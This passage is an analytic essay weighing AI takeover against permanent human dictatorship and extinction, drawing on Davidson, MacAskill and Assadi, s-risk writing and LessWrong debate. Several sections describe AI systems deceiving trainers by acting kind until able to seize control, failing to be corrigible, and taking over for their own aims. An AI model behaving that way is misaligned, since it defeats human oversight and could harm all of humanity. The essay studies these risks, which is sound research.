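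If the perils never end, permanence matters less for both extinction and tyranny. At a 20 percent risk of extinction per century, even a regime that no one could overthrow would last only about four more centuries on average before dying out with its subjects. Preventing a tyranny today, like preventing extinction, might only postpone it.

### AI takeover as concentrated power

In an AI takeover, the rulers of the world would escape every human check. That fits the definition of concentrated power, except that the "person or small group" would not be human. The fit is imperfect because, as Rose Hadshar points out in *Sense-making about extreme power concentration*, a takeover could leave most power with a few actors or spread it among many actors, none of them human. In *New 80k problem profile: extreme power concentration* (2025), she notes that some people treat human and AI takeover as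 distinct risks, while others find the distinction not very meaningful. Whether the rulers were human or AI would make little difference to the chances that people who had lost control could vote them out.

An AI takeover would also resemble a human dictatorship in how it would arise and how long it might last. According to 80,000 Hours, some of the dynamics that could let misaligned AI seize power could also let the humans who control AI do so. Once in power, AI rulers would have the advantages of a human dictator with an AI army, without the risk that the army would disobey. Their successors might still turn against them, or rival AI systems might fight each other, but people would have no particular reason to expect either to free them. Yudkowsky and Soares also describe the danger in political terms, warning against giving "absolute power" to a mind that would dominate and homogenise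 the universe.

This makes it hard for the reply to be consistent. Premise 2 treats concentrated power as reversible because people would still be alive and could in principle take control back. On MacAskill's estimate, people would usually still be alive after losing control to AI, so the same reasoning makes most of those outcomes reversible too. A defender can answer, probably correctly, that nobody could realistically take power back from a superintelligence, but Finnveden and colleagues say much the same of a human institution with loyal AI police and no rivals. A defender who sets aside the bare possibility of recovery in one case has to set it aside in the other. The comparison with AI takeover is therefore between two possible lock-ins, and which would be worse is a separate question.

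The asymmetry holds up better if a takeover would kill everyone, because a human dictatorship would leave people who might one day be free. How much better depends on how likely a takeover is to kill everyone, which is disputed. Yudkowsky and Soares think nearly every takeover would, while Greenblatt thinks about one in four would. The contrast with dictatorship is greatest for disasters that kill everyone and leave no successor, such as an engineered plague that also destroyed most other animals. AI could contribute to such a disaster without taking over, by helping a small group design the pathogen.

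## If both were permanent, which would be worse

If nobody could ever remove a dictator or an AI that had taken over, both outcomes would be equally irreversible, so which is worse depends on what each would do with the world. According to *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), researchers tend to regard an AI takeover as a catastrophe because people might lose control of their future, lose the capacity to lead flourishing lives, or all die. A human dictator could inflict the first two losses on almost everyone and might also kill a great many people.

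Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's analysis of AI-enabled coups, leans towards thinking that a takeover by AI would be less bad than one by humans (*Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Forethought, 2025).

### Which ruler would have better values

Davidson first compares ordinary people with ordinary AI systems. People often fall short of their own moral standards, partly because selfishness and cruelty helped their ancestors survive and still bring advantages today. Developers reward AI models for being helpful, harmless and honest, and can monitor them far more closely than a society can monitor its members. He finds current models more patient, honest and selfless than people, and expects this to remain true on average. But he sees a risk that developers will accidentally reward very capable systems for deceiving them.

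However, neither the AI nor the human who took over would be average. Davidson points out that people know roughly how much human values vary, but know much less about what future AI systems will value. A made-up example shows why this matters. Suppose the values of people and AI systems are scored so that higher is better, and each group's scores follow a bell curve. People average 0, with about two-thirds between −1 and 1, while AI systems average 1 but are spread twice as widely. If only those who score below −2 seize power, the average human dictator scores −2.4 and the average AI ruler −2.9, so the AI ruler is worse even though the average AI is better than the average person.

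Davidson argues that this overstates the danger. Willingness to seize power depends mostly on whether someone respects laws and other people's freedom, and only partly on what they want in the long run. An AI with admirable aims might take over to achieve them. The table extends the example by varying the correlation between bad values and willingness to take over. As before, about 2 percent of the people and 7 percent of the AI systems are willing.

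| Correlation | Average score of human dictators | Average score of AI rulers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.4 | −2.9 |
| 0.8 | −1.9 | −2.1 |
| 0.5 | −1.2 | −0.9 |
| 0.2 | −0.5 | +0.2 |

With these numbers, the AI rulers are better if the correlation is below about two-thirds. Davidson expects a fairly weak correlation for AI. A takeover would show that engineers had failed to make the AI *corrigible*, meaning willing to let people correct it or shut it down, but they might still have given it decent values. He thinks the correlation could be very strong for humans, since people who want absolute power are more likely to be narcissistic, manipulative or callous. They may also be sadistic or want revenge, which he considers less likely in an AI. But he acknowledges that a dictator with nothing left to fear might behave better than one still fighting for power.

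Davidson also gives weight to competence. An AI able to conquer the world would probably avoid enormous blunders that a human might make, though a dictator who followed AI advice could avoid them too.

### What an AI takeover would reveal

Davidson first published *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* as rough notes on the forum LessWrong, and readers raised several objections. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, thought Davidson was right if alignment is easy but wrong if it is hard. The difficulty of alignment affects both how likely an AI takeover is and how bad it would be. If alignment is easy, an AI that takes over may be mostly decent with one serious flaw, but if it is hard, the AI's aims could be almost anything.

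Another commenter explained why good behaviour in training may be weak evidence that an AI has kind values. A very capable AI that wanted only to make paperclips would be as nice as possible until it could take over, because niceness earns a high reward whatever the AI wants. Developers would see the same behaviour from a kind AI and an indifferent one. On this view, they would learn nothing new about the AI's values from a takeover, because they never had good reason to think those values were kind.

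Critics also cited *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a trained system learns a different goal from the one its trainers intended. In one example from the LessWrong discussion, a system meant to identify tumours learned to identify measuring rulers instead. Davidson had argued that AI would care about things people can recognise, because the world divides naturally into concepts that both humans and machines learn. Another commenter replied that such cases show AI failing to learn what its trainers wanted, which is different from learning something people cannot recognise. The critic agreed that researchers can usually work out what a simple system has learned and describe it in human terms, but expected this to become harder with more complex systems. The critic admitted that this was an intuition without strong evidence.

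Davidson himself raises the related worry that future AI systems may do most of their training on automated tasks, such as writing software, where a computer checks the result and nobody assesses whether the AI was kind. This could produce a drive to make progress every minute, or an aversion to anything unnecessary for the task. An AI ruler with such drives might fill the universe with activity that is almost worthless to people. He expects even these systems to create a lot of value, because they would also receive some training in being helpful, harmless and honest.

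That expectation is the weakest part of his case. It requires developers to fail at making the AI obedient while largely succeeding at making it good, even though they used many of the same methods for both. This is possible in some cases, one commenter argued, because an AI that developers only just failed to align would probably keep more human values than one from a project that failed badly. But Davidson has no way of knowing how narrow the failure would be. Another commenter read the same arguments and thought a human takeover would probably be better.

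### How current models behave

*Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) bears on Davidson's starting point, that today's AI is unusually nice. The study tested whether 24 models associated good things with helping others, asked them how altruistic they were, and made them choose between benefiting themselves and someone else. It found a marked gap between what the models said and what they did, so a model's description of its own kindness is poor evidence of how it would act.

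Other experiments used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other either accepts or rejects the offer, with rejection leaving both with nothing. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) assigned models greedy or selfless beliefs before they played. A greedy proposer was supposed to keep at least 70 percent of the money, but when both players were greedy, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 kept only 47 to 48 percent on average. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 kept nothing in several games where it was supposed to be selfless.

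The models were more generous than their assigned beliefs required, which gives Davidson some support. But even a selfish player has reason to offer a fair share, because the other player can refuse. The models' departure from the beliefs researchers gave them is also a little worrying, even in a kind direction, because an AI that does what it thinks best instead of what it is told might take over for good reasons.

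Neither set of experiments gave a model real money or real power. The most relevant evidence would show how an AI behaves when it believes it can seize control without being punished. One critic of Davidson compared AI to the helpful character in a detective story who turns out to be the murderer. Another commenter objected that an AI that plays a kind character in every situation is kind. But no AI has yet ruled the world, so nobody can know whether it would keep acting kindly in that situation.

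### What a permanent dictator might want

Human dictators differ too. In their Forethought article, MacAskill and Assadi argue that a world under a permanent dictator could be anywhere from "maximally bad" to "maximally good", depending on what the dictator wanted. The best case would need a ruler who wanted to do good and was willing to change the system of government, or even give up power, if that would help.

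There is an economic argument for expecting something near the good end. People may quickly run out of things they want for themselves, while there is always more good to do. For example, suppose a ruler's satisfaction is:

ln(x) + 0.001y

Here the ruler spends x on personal pleasures and y on moral causes. Because of the logarithm, each doubling of personal spending adds the same amount of satisfaction. A ruler with 500 units of wealth would give nothing away, because spending another unit on pleasure would add more satisfaction than giving it to charity. But a ruler with a million units would keep only 1,000 and give away the other 99.9 percent. A ruler with the wealth of whole galaxies could give nearly all of it to moral causes, even with only a slight wish to do good.

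MacAskill and Assadi doubt that this would be enough. Some selfish desires have no limit, such as the desire to live as long as possible or to collect as many stars as possible. The ruler's moral causes might also be mistaken, such as filling the galaxies with temples to a favourite god. The ruler might discover what is good and not care, or refuse to find out for fear of being persuaded.

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* examines rulers of this last kind. It describes fanatics as people who are certain they are right, divide humanity into good and evil, and will use any means to win. By its count, fanaticism was a major cause of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800. The essay imagines the leader of a theocratic state who obtains superintelligent AI in 2040 after decades of torturing and executing opponents. An obedient AI might try to do what he would want if he knew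 more and thought more carefully. But he might want above all to be more devout, and if he learned the truth, he would see that his life's work was a series of pointless crimes. An AI that cared about his interests might keep the truth from him and change the world to match his beliefs.

Some commenters in the LessWrong discussion were more hopeful about human rulers because almost everything people want beyond food and shelter involves other people, and even a cruel dictator wants somebody to love or fear him. Others replied that AI companions might eventually satisfy these desires better than people do. One suggested that Hitler spared his allies partly because he needed them, and that he might have killed more than 95 percent of humanity if he had been able to replace anyone.

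Another hopeful argument was that dictators usually care about what happens near them and have no strong views about distant galaxies, so people far away might live well even if those in the capital were miserable. A critic answered that a ruler who wanted to live as long as physics allows would use the matter in those galaxies as fuel.

### Tyrannies worse than extinction

If everybody died and no other conscious life followed, there would be no further happiness or suffering. Whether a permanent tyranny would be better or worse depends on whether the good in it outweighs the bad. A regime under which life was slightly worse than not existing would do a little net harm every year, and if it lasted long enough, the total harm could exceed that of any single disaster.

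Researchers who study the worst such cases call them *s-risks*, or risks of astronomical suffering. Center on Long-Term Risk's *S-risks* (2017) defines these as risks of severe suffering "on a cosmic scale", vastly more than all the suffering on Earth so far. The victims could be people, animals or digital minds. An s-risk need not make most lives bad. In an example from the same organisation's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, a future has 10³⁵ happy individuals, and an event adds 10²⁵ unhappy ones. There is only one unhappy individual for every ten billion happy ones, but still far more misery than there has ever been on Earth. Someone who simply added up happiness and suffering would think this future much better than extinction unless each unhappy life was at least ten billion times as bad as a happy life is good.

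A dictator might create suffering like this on purpose. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports a survey of 3,082 adults in six countries and analyses the 1,084 who met its criteria for inclusion. Researchers asked them whether they agreed that if hell did not exist, "we should create it" to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Pakistan, 11 to 14 percent agreed, chose "forever" as the right length of punishment for the worst people, and said that at least 1 percent of humanity deserved it. In China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, 19 to 25 percent gave all three answers.

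These numbers are alarming, but they are weak evidence of what anyone would do. The fanaticism essay acknowledges that the questions were abstract, the samples did not represent whole countries, and people who click through online surveys may not mean what they say. Most people who want revenge in theory might be horrified to see it carried out. Still, a world dictator would not be a random member of the public, and one person with unlimited power and a sincere belief in eternal punishment would be enough to carry it out.

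Such punishment would probably require AI that follows orders. An indifferent AI might kill people for their resources but would have no obvious reason to torture them. The essay therefore suggests that the worst futures may come from fanatics with obedient AI rather than from misaligned AI. Misaligned systems could still cause immense suffering, for example if they inherited their makers' cruelty. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* concludes that solving alignment seems neither necessary nor sufficient to prevent s-risks from AI.

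In *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, Simon Knutsson (2025), a philosopher who focuses on reducing suffering, counts the deaths in an extinction as a disaster for each person who dies. But he sees nothing bad in the absence of happy people afterwards, even if the planet stays lifeless. He concludes that efforts to prevent extinction should generally be limited to those that do not increase the risk of suffering on a vast scale.

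Knutsson argues that a driver may take a small extra risk with pedestrians' safety to rush an injured person to hospital and save them from chronic pain, but that it would be wrong to take the same risk just to increase somebody's pleasure. He thinks that anyone who tries to secure a huge and happy future is doing something like taking the risk for pleasure. If the future goes badly, its victims will not be the people who would have been happy if it had gone well, and nobody can ask the victims for their consent.

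The comparison also applies to parents, who expose their children to the possibility of terrible suffering without their consent. Most people do not think this makes it wrong to have children, so many will find the comparison less persuasive. Knutsson also doubts that happiness has any positive value, a view that few parents would share. But his argument does not depend entirely on that doubt, because someone who values happiness could still think it wrong to secure a better future for some people through the torture of others.

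### Reasons to prefer survival

Few tyrannies would be like hell, and people disagree about the more ordinary kind. In one online debate about AI regulation, a commenter wrote that extinction would be preferable to "a totalitarian stagnant state", and suspected that people pushing for totalitarianism had never lived under it. Another replied that they had arguably lived under such a regime and that their parents definitely had. This commenter also feared that AI would make totalitarianism more likely, and so supported a pause in AI development, partly to gain time to prevent it. A third pointed out that people who prefer extinction have never experienced extinction either.

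Stagnation and misery are separate harms. A regime might provide food, medicine and leisure while preventing anyone from changing the government or moving beyond its reach. Its subjects would lose much of what Ord means by humanity's potential, but they could still have friends, raise children and enjoy music. Most would probably consider their lives worth living. Anyone who thinks extinction would be better has to explain why losing political freedom makes those lives worse than nothing, even for people who say they are glad to be alive.

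A regime like North Korea's is harder to judge. The fanaticism essay says most of its 26 million people live in misery, with nearly half of them malnourished. Yet many work hard to keep themselves and their children alive, which suggests that they value their lives. This is imperfect evidence, because fear of death is partly instinct and people may stay alive for the sake of others. Survival would be no evidence at all under a ruler who used advanced technology to stop people from dying, as in the worst s-risks.

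Hope also gives people a reason to prefer survival. In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter argued that even if a dictator killed most of humanity, there would be an "ongoing possibility of change" that extinction would remove forever. That hope would be false if the tyranny were permanent, but even false hope can make a life more bearable, and lock-in makes change very unlikely rather than impossible. A tiny chance of freedom could justify enduring a dull or unfair regime, but it would be much harder to justify torturing people for millions of years so that somebody else might eventually be free.

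The ranking therefore depends partly on whether it is good for happy people to exist at all. Anyone who thinks so will usually prefer a comfortable tyranny to extinction, because trillions of contented lives would outweigh a great deal of injustice. Someone who cares only about preventing suffering would see no benefit in the tyranny's later generations and would worry about the few who suffered under it. People between these positions have to decide how much happiness, if any, could make up for one life of extreme pain. Their answer matters most for regimes that treat most people well and a minority horribly.

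People must also decide how much freedom matters apart from happiness. A kind, permanent dictator could make everyone content and still deny them any say in their future. Some people would consider this only slightly worse than a good democracy, others the loss of nearly everything that makes human history worthwhile.

How a human dictator compares with an AI ruler also depends on whether it matters that the beings who flourish are human. Someone who values happiness wherever it occurs might prefer a civilisation of happy, conscious machines to a grim human empire, even if the machines had killed everyone. Someone who cares about the survival of their family, their culture or their species could reasonably prefer the empire.

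## Comparing the two risks with numbers

A policy that lowers one of these risks may raise the other, so ranking the two outcomes is not enough. People also have to decide how much of one risk to accept in exchange for less of the other. In Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi give a formula for this. It compares an action with a baseline in which people waste the time or money they could have spent on it:

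(Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb)

Here x is the action and b is the baseline. Px is the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe if people take the action, and Pb is the chance if they don't. Kx is the average value of the future if they take the action and no catastrophe happens, and Kb is the same average for the baseline. Both values are on a scale where catastrophe counts as zero.

The formula is PxKx minus PbKb, rearranged to separate two kinds of benefit. MacAskill and Assadi call the first term the action's *existential impact*, which comes from changing the chance of catastrophe. The second is its *trajectory impact*, which comes from making the future better or worse if no catastrophe happens. Someone who follows Maxipok considers only the first.

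### A safer but worse world

The main example is a future in which small terrorist groups have bioweapons that could kill everyone, and the world's governments are deciding whether to form a strong world government. A world government would reduce the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1 percent to zero. But it would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and permanently increase authoritarian control, making the future 5 percent worse at every later time.

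If a future without the world government is worth 1 as long as people survive, then Pb is 0.99, Kb is 1, Px is 1 and Kx is 0.95:

(1 − 0.99) × 1 + 1 × (0.95 − 1) = 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04

The world government would do five times as much harm as good. Maxipok still recommends it, because a 5 percent loss is not drastic enough to count as an existential catastrophe. Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a shorter version of the argument, describes this as "saving the world in a way that makes it worse".

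The result depends on numbers that MacAskill and Assadi chose to make their point. If the terrorists had a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, the gain from the world government would be 0.10, well above the loss it would cause. Nobody knows how to measure a loss of moral diversity, and if that loss were half a percent, the example would favour the world government even with the original 1 percent risk. So the example refutes the claim that preventing extinction must always come first, but it can't show how often the two aims conflict in practice.

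### Adding the chance of recovery

A defender of the reply from irreversibility would object that the example assumes the damage is permanent. The formula has no separate term for recovery, but one is easy to add. The extension below is an illustration and does not come from MacAskill and Assadi.

Let d be the share of the future's value that is lost while the regime lasts, and q the chance that the regime is permanent. P now stands for the chance of avoiding extinction alone, because a permanent regime could itself be an existential catastrophe. On a horizon of a billion years, a regime that ends after a few centuries costs almost nothing. The average loss is therefore about qd, and the world government is worth having only if:

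qd < 0.01, or q < 0.01/d

If the regime makes life 5 percent worse, people should accept it as long as the chance that it becomes permanent is below 20 percent. If it destroys 90 percent of the value, that limit drops to about 1.1 percent.

The irreversibility asymmetry therefore depends on the value of q. On the modest reading of premise 2, people could in principle undo the concentration of power, which means only that q is less than 1. That is not enough to justify accepting a very harsh regime to remove a 1 percent risk of extinction, because a defender of the asymmetry would have to be nearly 99 percent sure that the regime will end.

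History alone might seem to justify that confidence, since a regime with a steady 2 percent chance of collapse each year will almost certainly fall. But suppose there is a 1 in 50 chance that AI lets the world government halve its yearly risk of collapse every decade, without limit. Such a regime would have about a 67 percent chance of lasting forever, so q would be at least:

0.02 × 0.67 ≈ 1.3 percent

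That already exceeds the limit for the regime that destroys 90 percent of the future's value, so a fairly small doubt about whether the historical pattern will continue can reverse the decision.

The answer also depends on how far ahead people look. If they count only the next century, a regime that lasts 100 years does as much damage as one that lasts forever, so the comparison depends on the regime's length rather than its permanence. Removing a 1 percent risk of losing the whole century to extinction gains the equivalent of one good year. A regime that destroys 90 percent of life's value cancels that gain in about 13 months. The table gives the limits for both horizons.

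| Share of value lost under the regime | 1% extinction risk removed: highest acceptable chance of permanence (very long horizon) | 1% extinction risk removed: longest acceptable regime (one century) | 10% extinction risk removed: highest acceptable chance of permanence (very long horizon) | 10% extinction risk removed: longest acceptable regime (one century) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 20 years | any | the whole century |
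| 25% | 4% | 4 years | 40% | 40 years |
| 50% | 2% | 2 years | 20% | 20 years |
| 90% | 1.1% | 13 months | 11% | 11 years |
| 150% | 0.7% | 8 months | 6.7% | 7 years |

In the last row, life under the regime is worse than not existing.

Someone who cares mainly about people alive today will probably want to look at the one-century columns. They can still accept a fairly long period of bad government if the risk of extinction is high enough, without relying on the irreversibility asymmetry.

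Between these extremes, the comparison depends heavily on the length of humanity's future. A 50-year regime that destroys 90 percent of life's value destroys the equivalent of 45 good years. Removing a 1 percent risk of extinction gains 1 percent of humanity's expected future, which must therefore be at least 4,500 years long to make up for the regime. In Thorstad's simplest model, humanity can expect only about 400 more years if the risk of extinction stays at 20 percent a century, but about 9,900 if it stays at 1 percent. The defender therefore needs evidence that humanity's expected future is long enough to outweigh a temporary tyranny, and that the tyranny would be temporary.

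Some of these limits are too strict. The example assumes that the world government is certain to be authoritarian. If the chance of that were one in ten, q could be ten times as high. A permanent tyranny might also arise without a world government. If there were a 5 percent chance of such a tyranny destroying 90 percent of the future's value, the limit in that row would rise from 1.1 to about 6.1 percent, because the world government would be replacing an existing danger.

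The limits become stricter if another civilisation might replace ours after extinction. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill thinks that even if no other species on Earth built a civilisation, there is around a 50 percent chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe. If such successors would be as good as a human civilisation, he suggests, preventing extinction might be worth 75 percent less than people usually suppose. Removing a 1 percent risk would then gain only 0.0025 instead of 0.01, and the highest acceptable q would be 5 percent for the mild regime and less than 0.3 percent for the harsh one. Anyone who cares about humanity in particular can reject this discount, because they would not see aliens as a substitute for human descendants.

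### When one risk raises the other

The world government in the example ends the danger from bioterrorism without creating a new danger of extinction. A real one might fail to do this, for example if its rulers handed control to AI. Bella, who raised that danger in a comment on Hutchinson's post, also thought it would be bad for alignment if governments, or anyone else who wanted power, believed that advanced AI would help them get it.

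If the world government adds half a percentage point to the risk of extinction, it halves the benefit of ending bioterrorism, so every limit for a 1 percent risk falls by about half. If it adds a full percentage point, the benefit disappears, and the government isn't worth having even if it is certain to fall. A smaller extra risk of 0.1 percent a century would still cancel the original benefit after about ten centuries.

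The end of the regime could also be dangerous. A world government might decay until it could no longer guard its weapons, or break up in a civil war fought with them. If the regime were sure to collapse, and its collapse had a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, it would bring back the whole risk that people had set it up to remove. A defender therefore can't always count recovery simply as a benefit, because its value also depends on how people recover.

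Concentrated power could also make extinction less likely. In its profile of extreme power concentration, 80,000 Hours notes that a single AI developer with no rivals would be under less pressure to skimp on safety. A world with one dominant country would not have wars between great powers, and fewer people would have access to dangerous biological tools. But rivals might take enormous risks before anyone reached that position, because they could win or lose everything. 80,000 Hours says it isn't clear whether the overall effect on other AI risks would be good or bad.

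### Are futures all or nothing?

Another way to defend Maxipok is to deny that a future could be 5 percent worse forever. Bostrom wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones. MacAskill and Assadi call a precise version of this *Dichotomy*. This is the claim that nearly all likely futures are either worth very little or close to one very high value, and that nothing people do can give the future a value in between.

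If Dichotomy is true, either a slightly authoritarian world government will lead to a catastrophe, or later generations will overcome its effects and build a nearly ideal society. It can't make the future just slightly worse. Trajectory impact is then negligible, and people can safely concentrate on existential impact.

One reason to believe in Dichotomy is that reasonably good societies might keep improving, so a civilisation good enough to achieve 1 percent of the best possible value might be bound to reach 90 percent. MacAskill and Assadi compare this to gravity, since an object that passes near a planet is either captured or escapes. But they object that a permanent dictator might not want to do good, and that even without a dictator, earlier decisions might prevent people from acting on what they had learned about morality.

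Another defence is that there may be a limit to how good the world can be, and getting close to it may be fairly easy. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a hundred billion people living happily and freely, with very little suffering and a flourishing natural world. Few people would trade this for a 0.1 percent chance of something even better and a 99.9 percent chance of painless extinction. If that society is already near the limit, most surviving civilisations might get that close too.

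But badness has no such obvious limit. A hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad, so the value of a permanent tyranny could be anywhere from slightly below ideal to far worse than extinction. MacAskill and Assadi estimate that there are about 10²² star systems within reach. If one happy solar system is nearly as good as the future can get, while misery gets worse with every additional system, then survival is bad on average once the chance of misery everywhere is slightly more than one in 10²². An advocate of Maxipok who relied on this defence might therefore end up favouring human extinction.

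The remaining defence is that the best use of matter and energy might be so much better than everything else that any future without it would be nearly worthless by comparison. Some evidence suggests that a few experiences are far better than the rest. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of love's joy, and in one survey more than half of the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as the second most intense. But the perceived strength of light, sound and weight grows roughly with the logarithm of the stimulus, and pleasure may work similarly.

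MacAskill and Assadi are undecided about this, but they don't think it would rescue Dichotomy. Groups may divide up space and use their shares differently. If one group puts a third of the available resources to the best use and the others waste theirs, the future will have about a third of its possible value, which is well inside the supposed gap. This argument works better with a few large groups, because the good and bad choices of thousands of independent ones might average out, so that most futures in which civilisation survives would have a similar value.

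They also argue from uncertainty. Someone who thinks Dichotomy might be true, but also takes seriously the possibility of a smooth range of outcomes, should expect a mixture, with plenty of probability on outcomes in the middle. They admit this argument is too quick, because the best futures could be so much better if Dichotomy is true that they dominate the average even for someone who thinks Dichotomy unlikely. But they distrust this reasoning, since it would give even more weight to more extreme theories, until the most extreme one determined the result.

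Maxipok doesn't need anything as strong as Dichotomy, though, because a good rule of thumb can fail in an invented case. It might be enough if most lock-ins that made the future worse would destroy more than 90 percent of its value. They would then count as existential catastrophes, so preventing them would already be part of following Maxipok. A loss that large is plausible for a brutal world dictatorship, but less so for a treaty that divides space a little unfairly.

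This may defend Maxipok, but it doesn't support the irreversibility asymmetry. Suppose a world government removes a 1 percent risk of extinction but creates a 2 percent risk of permanent tyranny. If that tyranny would be an existential catastrophe, the government makes existential catastrophe more likely, so anyone who follows Maxipok should oppose it.

### What people have estimated

Few people have published a figure for the chance of permanent tyranny, and those who have were not all estimating the same thing.

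| Who | Date | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan | 2008 | A world totalitarian government that lasts at least 1,000 years | Arises in the next 1,000 years | 5% |
| 80,000 Hours | 2024 | Someone uses technology to make totalitarian rule last indefinitely | Roughly the next century | About 0.3% |
| Tom Davidson | 2025 | An AI-enabled coup, however long the new regime lasts | 30 years | 10% |
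| MacAskill and Assadi | 2026 | Lock-in of any important kind, good or bad | This century | At least as likely as extinction |

80,000 Hours shows its working. Its profile of stable totalitarianism, which the author introduced in 80,000 Hours' *Why Orwell would hate AI* (2024), gives a 25 percent chance that technology will make permanent rule possible and a 25 percent chance that someone will then try to achieve it. It gives that person a 5 percent chance of gaining a decisive advantage and succeeding. Multiplying these gives:

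0.25 × 0.25 × 0.05 ≈ 0.3 percent

The profile summarises this as "below 1%" and stresses how uncertain it is. If all three guesses were twice as high, the result would be 2.5 percent. 80,000 Hours also says it changed the profile in response to feedback. David Althaus, who has written about the long-term risks from malevolent leaders, quoted the profile's figure as about 1 in 30,000, roughly a hundred times lower than the current one. The new figure could still be right, but an estimate that can change by a factor of a hundred is a weak basis for ranking risks. Althaus thought a less demanding outcome, in which a totalitarian regime controls at least a significant part of humanity's future, was considerably more likely.

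80,000 Hours puts the chance of success at only 5 percent partly because it expects other countries to resist. Althaus suspected that he disagreed with the profile about this. The low estimate is not a reason to stop worrying, because it depends on many people worrying enough to fight back.

Most of the gap between Caplan's 5 percent and 80,000 Hours' much lower figure comes from the different lengths of time they cover. If Caplan's risk were spread evenly over ten centuries, the chance of such a government arising would be about 0.5 percent per century. His estimate also depends on the number of countries. 80,000 Hours quotes him as putting the chance at 0.1 percent if that number doesn't fall, and at 25 percent if only one country is left.

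The 25 percent figure is more relevant to the world-government example than any of the overall estimates, because q is the chance of permanent tyranny once a world government exists. The 0.3 percent estimate from 80,000 Hours includes futures in which nobody sets one up, so it doesn't show that the world government is safe, even though it is below 1 percent. If q were 25 percent, removing a 1 percent risk of extinction would justify the world government only if permanent tyranny would reduce the future's value by less than 4 percent.

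Davidson's estimate has the opposite problem, because it is too high for an estimate of permanent tyranny. He put the chance of an AI-enabled coup at 10 percent over 30 years in *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, a July 2025 interview on The Cognitive Revolution. But the plotters might take over only one country, or lose power within a few years. If one successful coup in 20 led to a permanent world regime, the chance of such a regime arising this way would be 0.5 percent.

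MacAskill and Assadi consider lock-in this century "reasonably likely", though they include good lock-ins, such as a constitution that permanently protected people's rights. Whether lock-in is "at least as likely" as extinction also depends on how likely extinction is. MacAskill gives less than a 1 percent chance to an event this century that stops Earth-originating life from ever reaching the stars. If that is the kind of extinction they mean, their claim could be a modest one. MIRI's leaders put extinction at above 90 percent without a strong response from governments. At those odds the claim could not be true, because lock-in and extinction can hardly both happen, and lock-in would have less than a 10 percent chance.

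MacAskill's broader estimate, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, is that the variance of the future's value will fall by about a third in expectation this century. This figure is a change in how widely the possible outcomes are spread, not a probability. He thinks that by 2100 it will be much clearer how good the long-term future will be, and that most of the change will come from events other than human extinction or AI takeover. These might include a world government, the settlement of space or the design of new kinds of minds, only some of which would concentrate power.

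Probability estimates can affect the comparison far more than moral theory does. If extinction has a 5 percent chance and permanent tyranny 0.3 percent, tyranny would have to be about 17 times as bad as extinction for the expected losses to be equal. Only someone who feared suffering on a vast scale would judge tyranny to be that much worse. If the two were equally likely, a tyranny that destroyed 90 percent of the future's value would be nearly as important as extinction, and ignoring either would be hard to justify.

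### Why priorities have shifted

Organisations that work on these risks have begun to give concentrated power more attention. In 2024, 80,000 Hours listed stable totalitarianism as an "emerging challenge", below its top priorities. Its profile of extreme power concentration, which Rose Hadshar wrote in April 2025 and 80,000 Hours updated that December, gives the problem the highest priority. The new category is broader, since it includes small-group rule that is neither totalitarian nor permanent, so the higher ranking isn't a straightforward change of mind. The profile doesn't estimate how likely such rule is.

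In February 2026, MacAskill surveyed people at a summit on existential security and reported the results in a comment on Hutchinson's post. He asked them to rank nine causes by where they would assign a highly capable person who could do useful work on any of them. AI-enabled concentration of human power came first, ahead of misaligned AI that seeks power. AI's effects on knowledge and coordination tied for third with governance after AGI, and biological risks came fifth.

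MacAskill warned that the sample was tiny, with only 16 responses, and that the people who chose to respond were probably not typical even of those at the summit. The question was also about where one more person would be most useful, not which risk is greater. Someone might consider misaligned AI much more dangerous and still send the extra person to work on concentrated power because so few people already do.

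MacAskill guesses that the communities concerned with AI safety spend 10 to 100 times as much money and labour, adjusted for quality, on AI safety as on extreme concentrations of human power. Suppose that each doubling of effort on either problem removes the same fraction of the risk. If misaligned AI is ten times as great a risk but receives a hundred times as much effort, one more researcher will do about ten times as much good by working on concentrated power. If it receives only ten times as much effort, the researcher will do about as much good on either problem. So the survey result is compatible with the view that extinction is the greater risk.

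Hutchinson's post describes a wider shift, and she is unsure how much of it is justified. Besides the better prospects for alignment, one reason in its favour is that more researchers now work on alignment, so each additional one may achieve less. Another is the speed of AI progress. If AI went from nearly useless to superintelligent within days, nobody would have time to work out how to use it to seize power, and if progress were very slow, governments would have time to adapt. She thinks the actual pace falls between the two, which gives ambitious people time to make plans but may not give governments enough time to stop them. She also thinks the US government respects the separation of powers less, and is more hostile to AI safety laws, than people would have predicted for this stage.

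Those are reasons to think that concentrated power has become more likely, or that work on alignment has become less valuable at the margin. But Hutchinson also lists causes that could have changed people's minds without giving them better evidence. The turnover on OpenAI's board made the ambitions of some leading figures more vivid, even to people who should already have expected them. Political division in the United States has made protecting democracy feel more urgent. A power grab also seems plausible to more people than extinction does, so campaigners who want allies have a motive, perhaps unconscious, to talk about power.

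The commenters suggested other explanations. Matthew Rendall wondered whether longtermists had become less sure that survival is desirable because they now pay more attention to the possibility of immense suffering. Hutchinson doubted that this explained the shift, because she thought the best arguments for worrying about such futures had more to do with AI alignment than with humans holding power. Rafael Ruiz pointed to the argument that a civilisation could survive and still miss most of what it might have achieved. Hutchinson replied that this argument has been around since at least the late 2010s, so it could explain a recent change only if many more people had now read it.

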